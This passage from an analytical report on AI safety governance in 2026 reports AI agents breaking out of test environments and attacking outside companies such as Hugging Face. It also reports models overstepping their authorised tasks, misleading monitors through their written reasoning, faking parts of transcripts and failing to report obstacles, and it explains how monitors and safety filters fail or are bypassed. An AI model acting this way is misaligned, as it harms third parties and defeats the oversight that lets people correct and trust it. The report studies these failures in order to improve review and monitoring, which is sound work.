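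Approval also can't depend on knowing beforehand what a model can do, because organisations run cyber evaluations partly to find that out. It is safer for reviewers to assume that the model may misbehave and to ask what would contain it. AISI (2026) now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations behind the attack. The company estimates that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the alert that started the investigation.

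This estimate is encouraging but probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, then tested them on the same incident. A fairer test would use incidents the developers had never seen and would also count false alarms. Agents in a hacking test constantly do things that look like hacking, and staff will start to ignore pages if they get dozens a shift. Even a correct page helps only if someone acts on it, as the events of June 27 showed.

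In Anthropic's tests, a monitor's detection rate depended heavily on what it read. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during its break-in. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in mainly because that model had written about the harm it had caused, so always removing the reasoning would miss some incidents. It seems best to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

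OpenAI's monitors may have done better because its agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but that may not last. Järviniemi and colleagues found unsound justifications in models from several companies and warn that these could make monitoring harder. The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

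Monitoring must also be fast enough to limit the harm. AISI's agents were active for three days, so even a slow human response would have cut their activity short. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems in under an hour, so staff who took 30 minutes to respond to an alert might have been too late to protect some of those systems. For harm that fast, an organisation needs a monitor that blocks the action automatically or a network that never allows it. Anthropic's public filters would have blocked its three main incidents, but the instructions for any hacking test also trigger them, so the test could not run with the filters on.

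On this evidence, monitoring alone had a better chance than prior review against the unknown flaws at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a prior check would have been much better, because an offline machine can't attack anyone. At AISI, either could have worked. In practice the two overlap, because someone has to decide before a test starts whether to monitor it and who may stop it. Reviewers could also ask how soon anyone would notice if each assumption in a plan were wrong, which at Anthropic would have taken months.

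### Hindsight and the reviews that worked

All of this is much easier to see afterwards. In May, one of the first notes on OpenAI's message board was a request for a missing file, and it sat among millions of records from training and testing. To judge whether staff should have reacted, we would need to know how many equally odd events they saw that spring and how many were harmless. If there were 100 and only one led to a break-in, stopping for each would have interrupted 99 harmless runs. That might still have been worthwhile, since a short pause does far less harm than an attack on another company, but the choice is less obvious than it now appears.

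The explanations may also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Most of what we know about who missed which warning comes from the organisations themselves. METR's work at OpenAI focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier training incidents or the company's response, so the account of May and June is OpenAI's own.

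These three cases are also a selected sample, since they are available to study only because something went wrong and somebody looked. According to Axios, Meta has reported that its models hacked real systems during testing too, and an organisation that has never searched its records can't claim to have had no incidents. The sample also omits reviews that prevented an incident. If AISI's network controls stopped an agent in one of its other evaluations, nobody would have written a report about it.

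Looking only at failures can make any common practice seem dangerous. Perhaps many evaluations with no incident also relied on old judgements or on machines nobody had checked. Auditors could find out by examining a random sample of uneventful evaluations for the same faults. If the faults were just as common there, they would explain less about the incidents than they seem to.

If organisations routinely counted blocked attempts, including in tests where nothing got out, reviewers could begin to see which controls hold. On July 6, the day OpenAI brought its rebuilt library online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that later found another way out. A control worked both times, at least briefly, but the public knows about these attempts only because investigators were reconstructing an attack.

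## Company risk reports and decisions to stop AI work

Large AI companies assess whole models as well as single experiments, because a model may later write the company's code, help train its successor and answer questions from the public. They do this under safety frameworks, which are supposed to turn test results into decisions about whether to continue the work.

### From a test result to a decision

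The company first picks an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a *capability threshold*, the level at which that ability calls for stronger safeguards, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put those safeguards in place before work continues. Staff then write a risk report arguing that the remaining risk is or isn't acceptable, and the company's leaders decide whether to continue training, let employees use the model or release it.

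Anthropic's strongest models can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore applies a set of protections called ASL-3, described in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The protections include classifiers that detect and block dangerous answers, limits on who can get an exemption, and security against theft of the models.

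A company can still use a model internally after blocking its release. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for internal use and had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

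A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once applied to any AI that could seriously help people who want to cause harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that under the new wording, the AI must be able to replace experts who are hard to find. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help people who want to cause harm but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but is too narrow to be the only one. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obviously risky model even if it crosses no threshold. If he is right, outsiders can predict a company's decision better from its leaders' judgement than from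 its thresholds.

Unlike an IRB's refusal, which is binding, a risk report only advises company leaders, who can go ahead even if the assessment is unfavorable. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that Anthropic's current policy drops a promise to slow down or stop on its own if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

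### The August 2026 ratings

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes how Anthropic's ratings of four kinds of catastrophic risk had changed since the first report in February.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| AI that automates research and development | Low | Low, with less confidence |
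| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with more uncertainty |

On automated research, Anthropic reported that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. It judged that this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Its clearest tests have saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that further gains no longer show up, which makes a threshold hard to apply. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

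For misalignment, Anthropic separates known problems from hidden ones and breaks down the risk from each:

risk = chance that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unprevented

Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the terms. The terms also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 1% chance that testers have missed a serious hidden problem, and monitors normally miss 10% of harmful actions. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%. But a model that could hide a problem from testers could probably hide it from monitors too. If the monitors missed 90% of such a model's harmful actions, the result would be 0.9%. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models had a strong ability to plan or act without leaving visible traces.

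Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of the summer's incidents in cyber evaluations, although it thought its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The decision was sensible, but it also suggests that the formal argument is not very sensitive to evidence, since its conclusion hardly changed after models had broken into real companies.

### Eleven months without the filters

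The February report had missed the contractors with access to the models. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of these conversations at Anthropic passed through the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

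A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and also the logging, so reviewers never received an alert. Outside vendors had hired the contractors, often without checks that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got one of these jobs, such as red-teaming, which involves trying to make a model misbehave.

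Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but finding 30 harmless transcripts doesn't rule out misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. That gap matters because Anthropic itself thought an attacker could have got in through red-teaming. Staff could read the other 348 transcripts. Anthropic could also plant known dangerous conversations among the transcripts to see how many Sonnet 5 misses.

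Finding the gap so late counts against the review as a way to prevent incidents. Anthropic published a rating of "very low" while the filters were off, and its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reviewer could have found the problem by listing every way to reach a model and checking whether the filters covered each one. The August report did not close the gap either, because the filters had been running on this traffic since April.

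The review did much better at accountability. Anthropic explained the failure, corrected its February rating and acknowledged that other unknown problems of this kind are more likely to exist given the discovery. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked for them, so it would be a mistake to rank Anthropic below them because of this disclosure.

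Anthropic rigorously tests how well its filters resist attack. It built an automated system to attack its biological classifiers and compared the system's attacks with those of outsiders competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two each time rather than weeks or months. Such tests measure how well the filters work when they are on, but not whether they are on. Anthropic could check that by sending a harmless message that should trigger the filters through every route to the model each day.

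### METR's review of the misalignment rating

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20), METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July had been low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

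METR's reason for agreeing will get weaker as models improve. Its doubt about detection is more serious, because a "low" rating means little if the company would probably have given the same rating even if the risk were high. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the risk is high, and the methods yield a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 9%. If the methods gave a false "low" in 10% of high-risk cases instead, the chance would fall to about 1%. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic's methods.

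Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this problem affects the whole field. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on such tests.

Anthropic's record also gives some grounds for doubt. Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice dangerous behaviour, given that it found its agents' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the fourth incident was found while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Preparing for outside review evidently helped uncover that incident before the reviewers had read anything.

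A check that finds nothing is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data against its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The company stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping may be a good use of staff time, but planting a few bad examples first would have shown whether the check could find any.

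METR's misalignment review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the company's systems directly.

### What stopped work in 2026

The August report rated every risk low and does not seem to have stopped any work by itself. The clearest case of an assessment stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 28). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

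OpenAI seems to have made this decision because of the tests, though the summer's incidents may have made the company stricter. How much harm this avoided is much less clear. Customers dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have delayed the shelved model for commercial reasons anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. This comparison is with the previous released model, not the shelved one. If OpenAI ran the shelved model through the same tasks and published the results, outsiders could at least estimate how much misbehaviour the decision had prevented.

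Incidents prompted the training pauses. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and suspended riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic had previously argued that advancing capabilities did not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

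A pause prevents incidents while it lasts, but its later effect depends on what the company fixes in the meantime. OpenAI's brief halt in early July achieved little, since its agents soon got back online. Anthropic's pause looks more useful because the company tied it to installing real-time monitoring and strengthening the isolated environments in which agents run. Some of the riskiest tasks remained suspended until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned group had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

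These repairs may not fix the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats both reckless model behaviour and poor operational security as causes of the incidents. Better isolation limits the damage a reckless model can do but doesn't make it less reckless. The best available evidence that the repairs prevented harm would be the number of serious attempts the new controls block.

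Anthropic's next delay was a general precaution, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Smaller-scale research continues.

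Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. That is very little, but the estimate covers only the time gained. The delay could be worth far more than that if Anthropic used it to find another gap like the one in its filters, and perhaps less if it found nothing. The next risk report could list the faults that staff found and fixed during the delay.

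In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic would not generally release new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This is closer to a decision under a safety framework because it makes release depend on a specific safeguard. Outsiders could judge the decision more easily if Anthropic published the test that the filters must pass.

### The objection that companies grade themselves

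In all these cases, the company chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do, and it stood to make money from going ahead. Anthropic had one of the rated models, Mythos 5, check a draft of the misalignment section against internal records. In a 24-minute review, the model found part of the section more reassuring than the full record supported, and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic printed the criticisms and accepted that they were fair, but published the report without fully addressing them.

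Amodei replies to such critics that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He points to decisions that lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and support for a California AI safety law. These losses are real, and a company interested only in appearances would probably not have published the filter failure. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but now thinks that Anthropic discloses alarming information it could have kept quiet. But a company's willingness to accept some losses doesn't show that it would stop work when stopping was most expensive.

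Anthropic also lets outsiders review its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, may request an external review, but did not request one for the August report. METR has nevertheless reviewed parts of both the February and August reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

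METR has since gained much better access. From October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic had held a veto over the earlier misalignment review, although it removed nothing.

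Giving evaluators more access has not always made more evidence public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could publish their overall conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate worry when the evidence concerns how to speed up AI research. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

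Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such trust is misplaced. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about authority is the strongest. METR's ties did not stop it from publishing harsh criticism of Anthropic's methods while the company held a veto, but it has no power to halt a training run or a release. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could fund outside evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

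## Accountability and investigation after an incident

People usually read approval files most closely after an accident, when investigators, lawyers and journalists want to know what the organisation knew beforehand and who agreed to go ahead. A good prior review makes both much easier to find out. It is harder to establish whether expecting those questions makes anyone more careful.

### What an earlier review supplies

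A review can settle beforehand who may stop the work in the first hour after an incident, who will call the right people, and who must be told. AISI handled this part well in July 2026. After stopping its runs, it cut off all users' access to the models the same day and briefed the authorities, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law. It also worked with GitHub, where its agents had posted malicious code, to remove what they had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and tried to notify the victims on the Monday, but at first could reach only two of them. A plan can name the person who will contact victims and set a deadline, even when nobody can foresee who the victims will be.

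Over the next few days, investigators need to know which model the researchers used, what instructions they gave it, what it could access and which safeguards were off. They can compare the approved plan with how the machines were actually set up. At Anthropic, the machines' internet access didn't match the plan, and that mismatch explained much of what happened.

After an incident, people without a standard tend to judge what was done by its result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists case histories that described identical care but ended in either temporary or permanent injury. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A record written before anyone knew the outcome protects well against this bias. Investigators can use it to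 clear a researcher who took a reasonable risk, or to show that she had read the warning and went ahead.

Finally, a review can identify who approved the work. OpenAI's timeline does not name whoever approved the restart of its cyber evaluations on July 7. The company has since promised to clarify who may pause work after a misalignment incident and who may approve restoring it, which would at least let outsiders know whom to question.

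Investigators need logs to establish what happened, because an approval file can't show it. The transcripts that METR examined at OpenAI had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and most transcripts were missing small pieces. An approval file also leaves out whatever people knew but never wrote down, and a signature doesn't prove that the signer had read the plan.

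### The argument that review mainly manages blame

Three bodies of research suggest that institutions would keep reviewing projects even if review prevented nothing.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied the spread of auditing through British public life. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of control rather than the work itself. A biosafety committee does the same if it confirms that every project has a risk assessment but never visits the laboratory. Power argued that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, and everyone takes comfort from the result. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he added that professionals increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations, which makes them write defensively.

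In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, catalogued how officials avoid blame. They can present events favourably to the public, hand responsibility to someone else, or follow a fixed procedure so that nobody can fault their judgement. Committee review makes the last two easier. After an accident, the researcher can point to the committee's approval, the committee to its rules, and the university to the committee. Hood did not think blame avoidance was always bad, since people who fear blame may also define their responsibilities more clearly.

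American anti-discrimination law was vague about what compliance meant, and employers responded by writing policies and opening complaint offices. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. If regulators treat an approved protocol as proof of care in the same way, an institution has little reason to find out whether its review works.

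These arguments explain how an ineffective review could survive for decades, but none of the three scholars measured research incidents. A review can protect a university from blame and still prevent accidents.

### Whether answerability makes people careful

Defenders of accountability reply that people take more care when they expect to explain themselves to someone who can punish them. The best test is a randomised trial reported in Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), which covered 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials told some villages beforehand that government auditors would certainly check their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials had really cost. The guarantee of an audit cut the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage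 points. However, officials in those villages also gave more of the jobs to relatives, so they may have replaced one abuse with another that was harder to punish.

Laboratory experiments show that the kind of accountability matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this research and found that people think more carefully only if they learn they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and when they have already decided, they mostly defend the decision. Almost none of these conditions hold when a researcher fills in a risk form after designing the experiment,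 for a committee whose preferred phrases are well known.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) tests the effect of legal liability on medical care by comparing active-duty members of the US armed forces, who could not sue over care at military hospitals, with their families, who could. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of a lawsuit evidently changed what doctors did, but apparently without making patients safer.

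Assigning responsibility to particular people looks more promising. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied three decades of efforts to bring more women and Black people into management at 708 American workplaces. Employers that made specific staff or committees responsible for progress saw the broadest gains, while training or evaluating managers had the least effect. Employers chose their own programmes, so selection could explain some of the difference, but the result still qualifies Edelman's argument.

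Penalties after accidents also deter little by themselves, because accidents are rare. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points, investigators trace half of all incidents to their cause, and the penalty is a year's pay. The expected penalty is 0.05% of a year's pay, or about one hour's work. A purely selfish researcher would take the shortcut if it saved an afternoon. Most researchers care about more than the penalty, but such a weak deterrent is a good reason to check some projects in which nothing has gone wrong. Evidence from Indonesia suggests that inspectors should examine the work itself.

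### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They agreed on terms on July 29 and published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the team back twice to look at more data, which brought the total to six days and led to substantial revisions. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 onwards.

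The agreement excluded from the inquiry the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The inquiry therefore covered what the agents did and almost nothing about the people running them. It did not cover the decision to let the June 27 run continue, which was probably the most important one for accountability.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms. The investigators write that, apart from redactions they note, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, without which they could not have read so much material.

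Gyges objected to METR's work at Anthropic over social ties and dependence on the company, and those objections apply here too. METR and Redwood still published many findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so dependence on the company did not make the report flattering. The agreed scope seems a bigger problem than personal sympathy, because even a hostile investigator could not have answered questions the agreement ruled out.

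The investigators are frank about their limits:

- OpenAI supplied the data, and the team could ask for more but could not search the company's systems. It checked for gaps by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity.
- The team could not run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
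- AI agents did much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself joined the attack, and they made errors that the team did not notice for some time. The investigators can't rule out that the model misled them.

These terms also fall short of what METR asked for in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a full inquiry needs: complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data, and the ability to run every model involved. At OpenAI, the team got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. Its scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

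### What accident investigators can do

Investigators in older industries don't need the company's permission to examine an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, and Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 on a similar model.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | An agreement with the company | The board | The board |
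| Power to compel evidence | None | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides what to publish | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact | The board, within legal limits | The board, within legal limits |
| Power to order changes or fine | None | None | None |
| Use of the report in a lawsuit for damages | No special protection | The law excludes the board's report | The law excludes the board's conclusions |

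Neither board can punish anyone. They get their influence from having access to the evidence, choosing the questions and publishing a report. When the NTSB recommends a change to the aviation regulator, the government must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

Crash investigators need engineers who know the aircraft, and most of those engineers work for the manufacturer. The NTSB therefore lets the manufacturer and airline help establish the facts, but it bars their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. Investigators of an AI incident could use the company's researchers in much the same way.

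It is hard to tell how many accidents aviation investigation boards have prevented. Flying has become far safer since the 1960s, but engines, navigation, training and regulation all improved in the same period. The boards' findings have led to specific changes in design and procedure, which no one can yet show for investigations of AI incidents.

### How one disclosure led to another

Hugging Face's public account of the attack probably helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to search its records and stop its cyber evaluations.

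That search probably prevented further incidents, because Anthropic had believed the machines were offline and had no reason to check. It now knows of four incidents in about the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, three or four more would have occurred in another six months without a search, though this is a rough estimate from a small number of incidents. The search also let the victims fix weaknesses they had not known about.

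All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A fault in one supplier's set-up can affect several customers, so a public report can help organisations the investigators don't know about.

Detailed disclosures help more than bare announcements. Anthropic used OpenAI's account of how its agents behaved to build simulations that drew on the attack, and tested its own models in them. On July 6, OpenAI had also told JFrog, which makes the package library the agents broke into, about one flaw so that JFrog could fix it for other customers. But a disclosure only helps people who act on it, and AISI's tests began to go wrong four days after OpenAI's announcement.

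### The reforms and the evidence for them

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where they use tools. It bars internet access for high-risk work and is adding a second, independent layer of network controls. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which reverses the burden of proof. The responders who let the June run continue could not have called that alert false, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if someone had classed the alert as severe.

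Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Its cyber evaluations must now run offline by default, and someone must check this before each one starts. Outside testers must also have the model try to break out under supervision and confirm that the task is solvable. They must phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that might turn out to be false.

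AISI is adding controls on which sites agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR.

All of these reforms address faults that contributed to the incidents, but there is little evidence yet that they have reduced incidents. OpenAI has mostly tested whether the new controls would have caught the attack it already knew about. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, though models had exploited various misconfigurations. The search had no comparison group. AISI doesn't seem to have published any results.

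The best evidence concerns an earlier reform. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, such as rewarding models for cheating. To see whether such faults matter, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Removing faulty tasks therefore probably makes models safer, although the test exposed the model to such tasks more heavily than normal training would. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so adding a reviewer did not guarantee that faults would be caught.

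An AI company could collect outcome data fairly quickly, unlike an ethics committee. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. By the rule of three, about 70,000 comparable runs without a break-in would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. The company would need more runs because most of those break-ins hit the same victim for the same reason. It would also have to search the new runs at least as thoroughly as the old ones.

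### Blameless inquiry and liability

Software engineers often hold a "blameless postmortem" after a failure. They assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. They avoid blame to encourage candour, because an engineer who expects to lose her job won't volunteer that she ignored an alert.

Anthropic cites this tradition in its July report, writing that "we’re approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to find fixes because it stops a company from leaving the problem to its supplier, but it is less helpful to a victim who wants to know which company should pay. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said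 he believed there had been no malicious intent, but the absence of malice does not settle a negligence claim.

If a claimant can use an internal inquiry in court, the company's lawyers have good reason to keep it vague. Even small choices of wording matter. For example, a claimant would much rather quote OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response than its technical report's statement that they "could have".

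Aviation manages the conflict by separating prevention from blame. International rules say an accident investigation exists to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, courts can still decide who pays, but they can't base that decision on the NTSB's report. Reporting schemes offer similar protection. Denmark gave air traffic controllers immunity for most mistakes they reported, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Mistakes can hardly have become 60 times as common, so nearly all the increase must reflect better reporting.

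Such protection should have limits. The Danish scheme did not cover gross negligence or sabotage, and victims need some way to get compensation. A research institution could protect what staff tell the safety inquiry while leaving the logs and the approved plan open to everyone. A separate process could then use those documents to decide on discipline.

Admitting errors may also lead to fewer lawsuits than lawyers fear. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits after the University of Michigan's health system began to admit errors to patients and offer compensation. Claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline.

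### Reporting duties in December 2026

California and the European Union now require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027.

| Law | Status | Deadline | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer |
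| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nearly the same as California's |
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |

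California's law covers internal research. The statute, as published by CounselStack, requires the official reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

But the threshold is very high. A state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The law's clause on models that deceive their developer applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it exempts tests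 designed to elicit that behaviour. The public learned of the attack because the companies chose to disclose it.

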